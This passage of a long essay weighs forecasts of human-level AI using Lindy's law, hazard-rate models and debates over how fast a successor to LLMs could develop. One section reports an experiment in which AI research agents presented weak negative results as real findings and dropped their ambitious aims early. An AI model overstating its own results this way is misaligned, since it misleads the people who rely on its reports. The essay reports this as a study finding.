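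Constant risk and Lindy's law give similar medians here by coincidence. A constant hazard rate of 1/20 per year implies a median of 13.9 more years for deep learning, and Lindy's law implies fourteen, because deep learning is fourteen years old. The estimates differ more over longer periods, with the chance of displacement within a century being 99% under constant risk but only 88% under Lindy's law.

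The historical cases give a rough check on the figure of 1/20. The fourteen tenures in the comparison table add up to about 228 years, and nine of them have ended, which is about one ending per 25 years of tenure. Using that rate would lower the constant-risk figures to 18% and 33%. But the check is weak, because deep learning caused five of the nine endings.

### Where Lindy's law comes from

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law after a remark about comedians' careers in an article that mentioned Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) collects several derivations of it. The best known comes from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who reasoned that we probably aren't seeing a thing at a special moment in its life.

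Applied to deep learning, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If deep learning loses its lead within ten years, its whole tenure will have lasted 24 years or less.
2. The fourteen years so far would then be at least 14/24 of the whole, or 58%. We would be looking at it somewhere in the last 42% of its tenure.
3. If we are equally likely to be looking at any point in the tenure, the chance of being in the last 42% is 42%.

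The same steps with a and t in place of 14 and 10 give t / (a + t). Setting this equal to 1/2 gives the median, t = a. Setting it to 1/4 gives the 25th percentile, t = a/3, and setting it to 3/4 gives the 75th, t = 3a. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of standing for between 2.66 (a/3) and 24 (3a) more years. It fell twenty years later, within that range.

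Alexander's forecast of May 2026 uses the same quartile. His median wait is nine years for the next advance as large as the transformer and sixteen years for one as large as deep learning, equal to the present ages of the transformer and deep learning. Dividing these waits by three gives a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within about five. He concludes that someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years, which is about when many people who think LLMs are enough expect AGI.

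Unlike the three models above, his forecast is for an invention, which would still have to spread and develop. Alexander thinks both would happen quickly, for reasons covered in the next section, with the evidence on development time.

Ord also shows that Lindy's law can hold even if a method never gets any harder to displace. Suppose we think a method's hazard rate is equally likely to be 1/5 or 1/50 a year, for an average of 11%. A method with the higher rate has only a 6% chance of leading for fourteen years, compared with 76% for one with the lower rate. So if a method leads for fourteen years, it probably has the lower rate, and our average estimate falls to about 3% even though the method's own rate hasn't changed. If we start by treating every hazard rate from zero up to some maximum as equally likely, our estimates approach those given by Lindy's law the longer the method leads.

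People use the name for several different formulas, however. Mandelbrot's version says that the mean remaining life equals the age, whereas Alexander's and Gott's use the median. Ord points out that only one of them can be true of the same thing. Another version, which he attributes to Nassim Taleb, assumes that a thing's robustness wanders up and down at random until it falls too low, and gives a median remaining life of three times the age. For deep learning at fourteen, the difference is large:

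| Version | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Share of things that last to twice their age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean remaining life equals age | 46% | 66% | 25% |
| Median remaining life equals age | 26% | 42% | 50% |
| Random wandering | 14% | 24% | 71% |

We can compare the last column with the nine completed tenures. Seven of the methods led for more than seven years, three for more than 14, the same three for more than 28, and one for more than 56. Methods that passed 7, 14 or 28 years therefore had 13 chances to reach the next doubling, and they reached it in seven (54%), which is closest to the median version. Thirteen chances from a handful of connected cases can't settle which version is right, but they give no reason to prefer either of the others.

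### When the law fails

A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander was making a statistical argument from a single data point. Another found it strange that the predicted end date keeps moving later. If someone correctly predicts that a method will last eight more years, then seven years later, under the law, they should expect it to last another fifteen.

A third reader replied with an example from video games. If you keep defeating enemies in the hope of a rare item and don't know how rare it is, every failure is a reason to think it is rarer than you supposed, so your estimate of the remaining wait should go up. The discussion also produced an example where the estimate should go down. A passenger who has waited seventeen minutes for a bus should not expect to wait another seventeen, because they know from the timetable that one normally comes every twenty minutes.

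*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) makes that difference precise. Gott's reasoning is correct about a thing picked at random whose age we don't know, because half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. Once we learn the age, the only sound procedure is to take our earlier beliefs about total lifespans and rule out lifespans shorter than that age. This gives Lindy's law only if we believed beforehand that a life of 20 to 40 years was half as likely as one of 10 to 20, that 40 to 80 was half as likely again, and so on at every scale. So the law is reasonable when we can't identify a typical time scale, but it can be badly wrong when we can.

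In 1999, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by mid-2008, before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

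A baseball example is closer to forecasting technology. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had gone 79 years without winning the World Series, so by Lindy's law they had a 10% chance of winning it by 2005. If every team was equally likely to win each year, their chance was 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win is weak evidence for the second estimate, but that estimate was based on the number of teams competing, which is relevant and which Lindy's law leaves out.

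Gott's rule uses only a method's age, but in machine learning we also know how long other methods lasted and that recent takeovers took one to three years. This is still less than a bus passenger knows about when the next bus will come. If the spending that has driven progress had to level off around a known date, that would also be a reason to expect a higher hazard rate afterward. Ord notes that Lindy's law fades over time if we are sure the hazard rate is above some minimum, and that it breaks down when the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does in old age.

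It is also doubtful that we are asking at a random point in the period LLMs are in use. People ask how long LLMs will last because LLMs have become important or seem to be running into trouble, and neither happens at a random point in that period.

Ord adds that Lindy estimates are always well calibrated in one sense. If we apply the law every year to a method that lasts exactly twenty years, half the estimates are too low and half too high, but most are poor. At age five, for example, the estimate is five more years when the method has fifteen left, and at age fifteen it is fifteen more years when the method has five left.

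Alexander largely accepts these limits. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the same month, recommends modelling the process wherever people understand it and keeping Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance". Its example is two geysers, one that last erupted ten minutes ago and one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the first to erupt again much sooner. This is a fair defence of the law as a starting point, but it doesn't justify using the law alone once we have records of several earlier methods.

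### From replacement to human-level AI

All these figures are for how long deep learning will keep its lead. If LLMs and other current systems can't reach human-level AI, we also have to add the time it takes to develop the successor.

If development takes seven years, the successor must appear within three years for human-level AI to arrive within ten. The chance of that is 3/16 if all tenures from 10 to 30 years are equally likely, 1 − e<sup>−3/20</sup> if the risk of replacement is constant, and 3/17 under Lindy's law. The table shows how the chance of human-level AI within ten years changes with development time.

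| Assumption | No delay | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely tenures | 63% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Constant risk | 39% | 33% | 22% | 14% |
| Lindy's law | 42% | 36% | 26% | 18% |

A seven-year development delay lowers the result by 24 to 44 percentage points, and once it is included, the results under the three assumptions differ by at most five points. People who disagree about the date would therefore gain more from discussing how long development takes than from discussing the shape of the hazard curve.

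In the table, a successor takes over at the same time as it produces its first notable result. In practice it would probably produce impressive results a year or two before most leading systems adopted it, and its development would start with those results. If the gap were two years, seven years of development would end five years after the takeover, so the five-year column would apply.

Human-level AI might also need more than one replacement. If the risk of replacement is a constant 1/20 per year, there is a 61% chance of no replacement in the next ten years, a 30% chance of exactly one, and a 9% chance of two or more, compared with 39% for at least one. If two replacements are necessary and seven years of development follow the second, the chance of human-level AI within ten years is about 1%. This is the strongest form of the argument from the field's youth because it depends only on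 the claim that the field is still two large steps from its goal, but nobody has a good way to count the steps.

A successor may also fall short. Suppose each new method has a 50% chance of being good enough, and the field moves on to another whenever one isn't. If the hazard rate is constant, this has the same effect as halving it to 1/40 a year. The ten-year probability with a seven-year delay then falls from 14% to 7%.

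Someone who is certain that LLMs will fail can therefore make a reasonable case that human-level AI is more than ten years away, but needs further assumptions to argue that it is decades away. With a seven-year delay and constant risk, the chance of human-level AI within twenty years is 48% if the first successor is good enough, and 28% if each successor has only an even chance of being good enough. To be confident that it will take more than twenty years, a forecaster has to believe that successors often fail, that several are needed, or that they will arrive or develop more slowly than assumed here.

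### Allowing for the chance that LLMs succeed

Few people should be certain that LLMs will fail. Let p be the probability that the current method can reach human-level AI. The chance of human-level AI by a given date is then

P = p × F(current) + (1 − p) × F(successor)

F(current) is the chance that the current method reaches human-level AI by that date, given that it can reach it at all. F(successor) is the chance that a successor reaches it by that date, given that the current method can't.

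This example assumes a ten-year period and an F(current) of 60%. With constant risk and one replacement followed by seven years of development, F(successor) is 14%. If p is one half, the result is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 14% = 37%. The table varies p for three views of the successor.

| p | One replacement, no delay | One replacement, 7-year delay | Two replacements, 7-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 14% | 1% |
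| 0.25 | 45% | 25% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 55% | 48% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If a successor would develop slowly, the result depends almost entirely on p, ranging from 14% to 60% or from 1% to 60%. If it would develop quickly, p matters much less. Alexander expects a quick successor, so he can accept his opponents' doubts about LLMs and still expect AGI fairly soon. Someone who expects a long wait must assume both a low p and a slow successor. The section on whether human-level AI needs a new method covers the evidence on p.

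The formula ignores the possibility that a successor reaches human-level AI first even though LLMs would have reached it later, which makes the result slightly too low. It also assumes that LLMs' progress doesn't affect the search for a successor, although laboratories would probably search much harder if LLMs stopped improving.

### Davidson's and Wentworth's forecasts

Davidson considers the age of the field rather than that of a method. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort has gone into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and as cheaply. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

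Davidson begins with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event that has not happened in any trial so far. He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, up to the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the next sixteen. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the field's first year and 91% in its first ten, which no one who knew anything about research would have believed.

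He therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower chance for the first year. He favours something between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. If the chance in the first year was 1/N, and n years have since passed without success, his preferred rule gives the chance of success in the next t years as

t / (n + N − 1 + t)

This is Lindy's law with N − 1 years added to the field's age, n. With N = 300 and n = 64, the field counts as 363 years old, and the chance of AGI within sixteen years is 16/379, or 4%.

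In this model the field's age hardly matters, because 64 years without success lower the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon, and that anyone whose estimate is now very low must have started with a very low one. This counts against predictions based on the field being either young or old.

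The figure rises if a trial is a unit of effort instead of a year. Counting researcher-years gives 8% by 2036, and counting increases in the computation used to train the largest systems gives 15%, because the number of researchers and the amount of computation were both growing quickly. Davidson's overall estimate is about 8%, which includes a small allowance for AGI being impossible, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his main model's, because by then only one step might be left.

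Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close existing systems were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. The systems of 2026 can do much more, so the omission may now make the figures too low. They are best used as a starting point and adjusted for what AI can do.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, relied on the kind of judgment that Davidson left out. In 2022 he guessed that deep learning was about one advance as large as the transformer away from human-level AI. He expected that a model that improved on recent ones as much as they had improved on the models before transformers would be at least human-level.

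He estimated the timing from the gaps between earlier changes. He had expected deep learning to follow the older pattern, in which excitement about a method died down after ten or fifteen years and a new wave then began. Instead the transformer came after about five years, before the excitement had died down. Five more years had passed by 2022, so by simple extrapolation the next change was due. He gave a 20–30% chance of human-level AI in around five years. His median was later, partly because he thought the next advance would be harder. He didn't explain why, in case that helped someone make it.

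Like the bus passenger, Wentworth thought the change was becoming overdue. But he also said that if another year or two passed without it, he would expect a much longer wait, which fits Lindy's law. Based on the transformer's age in 2022, the law gave a median date of 2027 for the next such advance, and by 2026 that date had moved to 2035.

After OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, he still thought human-level AI was probably one such advance away, and roughly ten years off, unless those models proved able to improve themselves. His count of missing advances is hard to test, because it stayed at one even though reasoning training could have qualified as the missing advance. By one estimate, reasoning training improved models as much as the transformer had, when both gains are measured as equivalent increases in computation.

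## Whether a successor would now develop faster

If LLMs can't reach human-level AI, the chance of reaching it within ten years depends heavily on how long a successor takes to develop. The seven years used in the calculations above were only an example. Some people think a successor would take well over a decade, and at least one thinks it could take weeks.

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) expects some method beyond LLMs to appear eventually, but thinks it "extremely unlikely" that one could go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Bouchard sets a high bar for AGI, which must match people in reliability, creativity and handling new problems, and learn from a single example wherever a person can.

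### From the first obscure paper or the last?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's methods might lead to AGI, replied with the example of LLMs. In 2018, he wrote, LLMs were the subject of a paper or two that almost nobody took seriously, and the best AI systems could not pass a science test for thirteen-year-olds. Seven years later, companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into LLMs, and LLMs could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that would have sounded absurd if anyone had predicted it in 2018.

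Byrnes suggested starting from roughly even odds that a successor would take seven years or less to develop. He said he wouldn't have objected if Bouchard had put the chance below 20%, but he read Bouchard's "extremely unlikely" as meaning below 0.1%. Bouchard had given that figure for AGI by any route within seven years, but never put a number on the narrower claim about a successor.

Bouchard replied that LLMs had not become AGI in those seven years. Most people who expected them to succeed soon thought it would take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. If LLMs never reach AGI, as Byrnes himself believes, their history shows that a method can improve very quickly, but not that it can reach AGI quickly. Byrnes's example can't fully answer this objection.

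Bouchard's own examples covered longer periods, such as the time from backpropagation to AlexNet. Two others came from well-known researchers who are pursuing alternatives to LLMs and published their plans in 2022. Yann LeCun wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan. In 2024 he said that reaching human-level AI this way would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Rich Sutton's Alberta Plan aims at programs that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton gave a 25% chance that we will "understand intelligence" by 2030, though it is unclear whether he meant that anyone would have built it by then.

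| Interval | Years | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1970) to AlexNet (2012) | 42 (Bouchard counts 41) | A gestation that ended with an image-recognition contest |
| LLMs from 2018 to 2025 | 7 | The first part of a development time that hasn't ended |
| LeCun's plan (2022) to human-level AI | at least 12 | His own estimate |
| Sutton's plan (2022) to understanding intelligence | 8, with a 25% chance | His own estimate, possibly without the time needed to build anything |

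None of these intervals is a completed development time. Bouchard acknowledges that the two researchers' estimates are also closer to goals than forecasts. LeCun has told people to distrust anyone who promises AGI within ten years, himself included, and Sutton said we should aim for 2030 while "knowing that we probably won't succeed". Still, as Byrnes pointed out, Sutton's 25% is hard to reconcile with "extremely unlikely".

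Much of the disagreement was about when to start counting. Late in the exchange, Byrnes agreed that development takes much longer than seven years when counted from the first obscure paper. He was disputing how long it takes from the last obscure paper, after which the results are impressive enough for people to notice.

Suppose someone published a core idea in 2012, a follow-up in 2030 makes it work well, and it leads to AGI in 2034. Bouchard would count 22 years and Byrnes four. Byrnes's count measures development time, so Bouchard's 42-year example shows that the wait before development starts can be very long, not that development would be slow.

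### How short could development be?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes makes a much stronger claim than he defended in that exchange. He thinks a successor would go from its first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, within two years and possibly within a week. He guesses this would take between zero and thirty person-years of research. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same step.

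His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The human brain shows that a fairly simple learning method can produce general intelligence. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and the same design invented farming, science and rockets.
2. LLMs became impressive early because they learn by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to work its way up from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess, so it would look useless for most of its development.
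3. It would attract attention only once it could do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would probably have stopped it from getting that far.

He also guesses that training a human-level system would take a thousand times less computation than training the LLMs of 2022, so something like a single gaming graphics card could do it. In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten chips, each more powerful than that card, and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

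With the constant risk of replacement assumed earlier, cutting the guess for development time from seven years to two raises the chance of human-level AI within ten years from 14% to 33%. Byrnes expects development to be very quick, but he says the new method is "probably 5–25 years" away. He thinks most of the difficulty comes before anyone notices the method.

Several readers of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted the first part. One, whom others in the thread call Ryan, argued that weaker versions of the new method would come first, and that researchers would combine them with LLMs and run them on huge clusters of chips long before anyone found the most efficient version. He expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also pointed out that a thirty-page guide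 could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took many years of work to develop.

Go supports both sides to some extent. Between the fifteenth and fortieth hours of one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best, while the total computation used less than tripled. Ryan warns that such a run makes progress look too easy. He estimates that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times more computation if developers choose the best design for each level. Research also took longer than any one run, as programs needed about four years to go from beating a professional with a four-stone head start to beating Lee Sedol without one.

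Another reader argued that because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's method is probably a collection of parts that each help somewhat. If there were twenty such parts, researchers might have a weak or very expensive AGI after finding a few of them, and then need years to find the rest. A third reader answered that this may not apply to people who copy a finished design. Engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder versions, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

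Byrnes replied that the early, weak versions might exist, but they would do nothing LLMs can't already do, so they would come before the point where he starts counting. This is consistent, but it makes part of his claim true by definition. As LLMs improve, a successor has to achieve more before he starts counting, so the development time he measures would shrink even if nobody worked any faster.

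The earlier replacements support Ryan's view that weaker versions come first, although not long before the stronger ones. Neural translation and deep networks for speech each went from promising to clearly better in about two years. But each only had to beat an existing program at one task, and general intelligence could take much longer.

### The scaling that is already done

Scott Alexander expects quick development for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on any theory of the brain. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which companies won't have to do again. If someone invents a new method in 2030, he says, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

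We can roughly estimate how much time this might save. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used in leading training runs has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow about 1,000 to 3,000 times in five years, and the 30- to 300-fold increase that Ryan mentions would take two to four years. A laboratory that already owned the chips could in principle make either increase in a single step.

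Researchers would still have to learn how to use existing data centres to train a successor. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. For a new method, researchers would need new experiments to find out which settings work, what data it needs and whether results from small models hold for large ones. They could run many of these experiments at once in existing data centres, but some would have to wait for the results of others.

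Alexander's argument also requires a laboratory to be willing to bet on an untested alternative to LLMs. He doesn't expect this while LLMs keep improving with scale, because the risk would be unnecessary. If they stopped improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try proposals they already have, followed by progress at the old rate.

It seems optimistic to expect a successor within a few months. After expert systems failed, researchers had several candidates to choose from, but about 22 years passed before a single method led the whole field. Today's laboratories are much richer and could test candidates far faster. But faster testing would only bring a successor sooner if one of the candidates works, and we can't infer that from the laboratories' wealth.

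### What could slow a successor down?

#### Chips and software

Byrnes thinks a new method would develop faster than LLMs did, partly because researchers have better tools. He named PyTorch and JAX, two software libraries for building and training neural networks. Bouchard pointed out that both already existed in 2018, and Byrnes answered that they have improved a lot since then. For example, a PyTorch feature from 2023 can make programs run up to twice as fast. He was also thinking of tools for spreading training across many machines, saving partly trained models and monitoring their progress.

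The forum user titotal objected that developers have optimised most of these tools for today's methods. He suggested that someone in 2020 could have argued in the same way that years of work on Google's search engine would make it quick to build LLMs. Byrnes agreed that only some of the tools would carry over, but gave examples of tools that had done so before. Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine, came out of the boom in cloud computing and later helped machine learning researchers. People also use JAX for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Bouchard accepted the point about general tools like Docker but doubted that PyTorch would help much outside deep learning.

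So how much existing software and hardware would help a successor depends on how different it is from LLMs. A new kind of deep network, such as LeCun has in mind, could use almost everything developers have built for LLMs. A method unlike today's networks would have to do without much of the software. It could also run poorly on existing chips, which Hooker calls losing the hardware lottery, and that would remove much of the advantage Alexander expects from existing data centres.

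#### Money and people

Bouchard argues that funders have little interest in fundamental research outside the mainstream, and says that even Sutton, one of the field's most respected researchers, has described such work as hard to fund. Someone may already have written the key paper, failed to get a grant, and taken a job building a commercial LLM application.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Many skilled people could therefore switch to a successor once it looked promising, but until then most of them have good reasons to keep working on LLMs.

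LLMs also make it harder for rival methods to earn money while they are still being developed. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that a new method will struggle to attract customers or attention until it does something LLMs can't, and LLMs can already do a lot. In the 1990s, companies could at least sell neural networks for reading cheques. A new method today would have to compete with a chatbot that does many such small jobs fairly well.

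How much this matters depends on the cost of properly testing a new idea, and estimates of that cost differ by a factor of thousands. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* put a human brain's lifetime computation at very roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That much computation cost about $200,000 at the time, and the reader expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A university group could afford either amount. Bouchard instead uses a common estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for the brain, which is about the speed of each of the three fastest supercomputers. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would have cost nearly $700 million at the price when the comment appeared.

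If the lower figure is right, hundreds of small groups can test their ideas at full scale, and it matters less that the big companies all favour one method. If the higher figure is right, almost nobody outside those companies can run such a test. The brain may also be a poor guide to what a computer needs, since a machine could be either much less efficient than the brain or more efficient.

The same reader gives AGI about a 20% chance within ten years even if LLM progress stalls, partly because experiments on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable. This falls between the constant-risk assumption's estimates of 14% if development takes seven years and 33% if it takes two. The agreement is not strong evidence, because all three figures rest on guesses.

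#### Missing ideas

More resources help most when people know what to do with them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers the objection that if a far better method existed, someone would have found it by now because it would make so much money. He replies that valuable ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for a long time. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has long carried a million-dollar prize, yet it may have a short, elegant proof that is hard to find.

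This is a good defence of the claim that a better method could exist, but it also weakens the case that we will find one soon. If people can overlook a simple idea for decades despite a large reward, increasing the reward may not help much. One of Byrnes's readers similarly argued that neuroscientists still don't agree on how the brain learns, even though their field is old, so the failure of LLMs would be no reason to expect anyone to work this out within ten years.

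Byrnes thinks that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can quickly fill in the details from about 100,000 existing papers. Those papers would speed up development once researchers had the outline, but researchers have been publishing them for decades without finding it.

### Does AI now speed up AI research?

Human researchers had to find and develop past successors themselves, but they could use the current method to help with the next one. This could make both the search and the development faster than in any historical case.

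Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this effect is for AI as a whole. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive, which produces still better algorithms. In their simplest calibration, the acceleration sustains itself if

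r × e × c > 1

Each letter stands for one step of the loop:

- r is how much algorithms improve with more research, measured in percentages. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling every year.
- c is how much AI capability rises when algorithms get more efficient. They put it at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
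- e is how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one point on that index. It is the hardest of the three to measure.

With r = 1 and c = 6.5, e must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The rough estimate of e since coding agents launched is 9%.

If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, AI gains about 4.5 points on the index (6.5 × ln 2). If each point raises research productivity by 15%, research becomes about twice as productive, which is enough to keep up the pace. If each point raises it by only 9%, research becomes about one and a half times as productive. Each round of the loop then adds less than the one before, so progress would slow down without more people or chips.

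The 9% is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In one survey, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview puts the figure at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

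These figures mostly describe how AI helps people improve LLMs, and it may help less in the search for a successor. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes much more. An agent can test a faster piece of code within minutes, but finding out whether a new architecture beats the transformer may take a large training run, because some methods show their advantage only at scale.

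They also warn that if agents speed up some tasks more than others, the result can be a "growth spurt" that fades. Suppose half the work of developing a new method is programming and half is deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents make the programming ten times faster and don't help with the rest, the project takes 55% as long as before, and even infinitely fast programming would only halve the time.

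An experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, suggests that the two halves do differ in this way. In most tests of AI as a researcher, the task is to improve a fixed score, and agents have beaten human experts at several such tasks. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research in which nobody knows in advance what counts as success. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results.

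The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

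Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one company's system. They plan to test newer models, and models have improved so quickly that a result from mid-2026 could soon be out of date.

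For now, though, the agents' weaknesses matter most in the search for a successor, where researchers have to recognise dead ends and decide what would count as progress. The agents' strengths would be more useful after a first notable result, when much of the work is engineering that researchers can check. AI is therefore more likely to shorten a successor's development than the wait for its first result. Byrnes expects LLMs to help little with the search. In *Foom & Doom 1* he compares them to PyTorch and Google, which are useful tools for the people who will find the next method, and doubts that LLMs will ever find it by themselves.

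## Whether human-level AI needs a new method at all

How long a successor takes matters only if the current method can't reach human-level AI. If development takes seven years, the ten-year forecast above ranges from 14% to 60%, depending on p, the probability that the current method can.

Reasoning training arguably added to the current method without replacing it, so much depends on which future changes would count as additions too.

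### What the doubters think is missing

Rich Sutton's main concern is that LLMs don't learn on the job. Developers train an LLM and then freeze its weights, so using it doesn't change them. An office worker whose boss corrects her on Monday does better on Tuesday, but an LLM repeats the mistake unless someone includes the correction in its input.

A related complaint is that neural networks need too many examples. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, on 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is over 18 years of continuous play. AlphaStar then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top level.

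Yann LeCun stresses that AI needs a model of the world. People rarely write down what everyone knows about physical objects, so he thinks a program can't learn it from text. Video contains more of this knowledge but is harder to learn from, because nobody can list every possible next frame and give each one a probability, as an LLM does with words. In September 2026 LeCun was still calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French site Alliancy.

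Gary Marcus has argued for nearly thirty years that neural networks fail under "distribution shift", when they are given cases unlike their training data. For example, a network trained on photographs of bananas may not recognise a cartoon banana. In *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (2025), he takes a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers as confirmation that reasoning models have the same weakness. He also reports that Sutton has thanked him for his criticisms of LLMs and agreed with them.

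These complaints don't show that the gaps will last. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, tries to show why they might. He thinks people who expect AGI soon reason like this:

1. AI can now do many tasks that it couldn't do before.
2. It may still do much worse on truly novel tasks.
3. Current research will soon fix that, because the range of tasks keeps growing.

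Tsvi asks what justifies the third step. He points out that a person who knew everything an LLM knows could do far more with it. Children also form most of their concepts themselves before they learn the words, whereas he thinks LLMs mostly copy concepts that people have already put into words. He thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through a very long search, and that researchers have found only a few.

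This is a good argument against simply extending a trend. But it relies on LLMs being poor at novel work, and both men wrote before the 2026 results.

### The AAAI survey

The best-known evidence of expert doubt comes from AAAI, the American AI society, which surveyed its community for a report by a panel of 24 researchers (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

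The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose embodied AI (robots and similar systems). If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% figure is based on about 150 to 260 people.

The question's wording matters more than the numbers. "Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, so "unlikely" is a more pessimistic answer than it would be for LLMs alone. But "scaling up" is narrow, so someone who thought in 2023 that LLMs needed a new kind of training as well as more computation would have had to answer "unlikely", even though developers added reasoning training the next year. The question also didn't cover when AGI would arrive.

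The 76% is the share of people who doubt scaling, so it also doesn't mean that p is 24%. If the doubters gave scaling a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the overall average would be 32%. Using that as p, with a seven-year delay for a successor, gives a 29% chance of human-level AI within ten years.

Many respondents also seem to have had a larger change in mind. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought symbolic techniques, such as those used in expert systems, would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. Most of this group said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they may have favoured such techniques more than the field as a whole.

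The panel's list of gaps overlaps with the critics' and, according to The Decoder, includes long-term planning, continuous learning, causal reasoning and a structured memory for past events. On embodied AI, however, the panel wrote that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for human-level performance, and that it saw no intrinsic obstacles so far.

### The case that today's method is enough

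Demski began with the observation that LLMs had gone from writing like a primary-school pupil in 2018 to answering like a graduate student in 2024. It would be an odd coincidence, he argued, if they stopped at about human level. Tsvi replied that it would be no coincidence at all, because LLMs learn from what people write. Demski accepted this and offered a better argument, about how each stage of training raises the limit:

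- A model that only predicts human text can at best match what people write.
- Training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, since they can often judge an answer they couldn't have produced.
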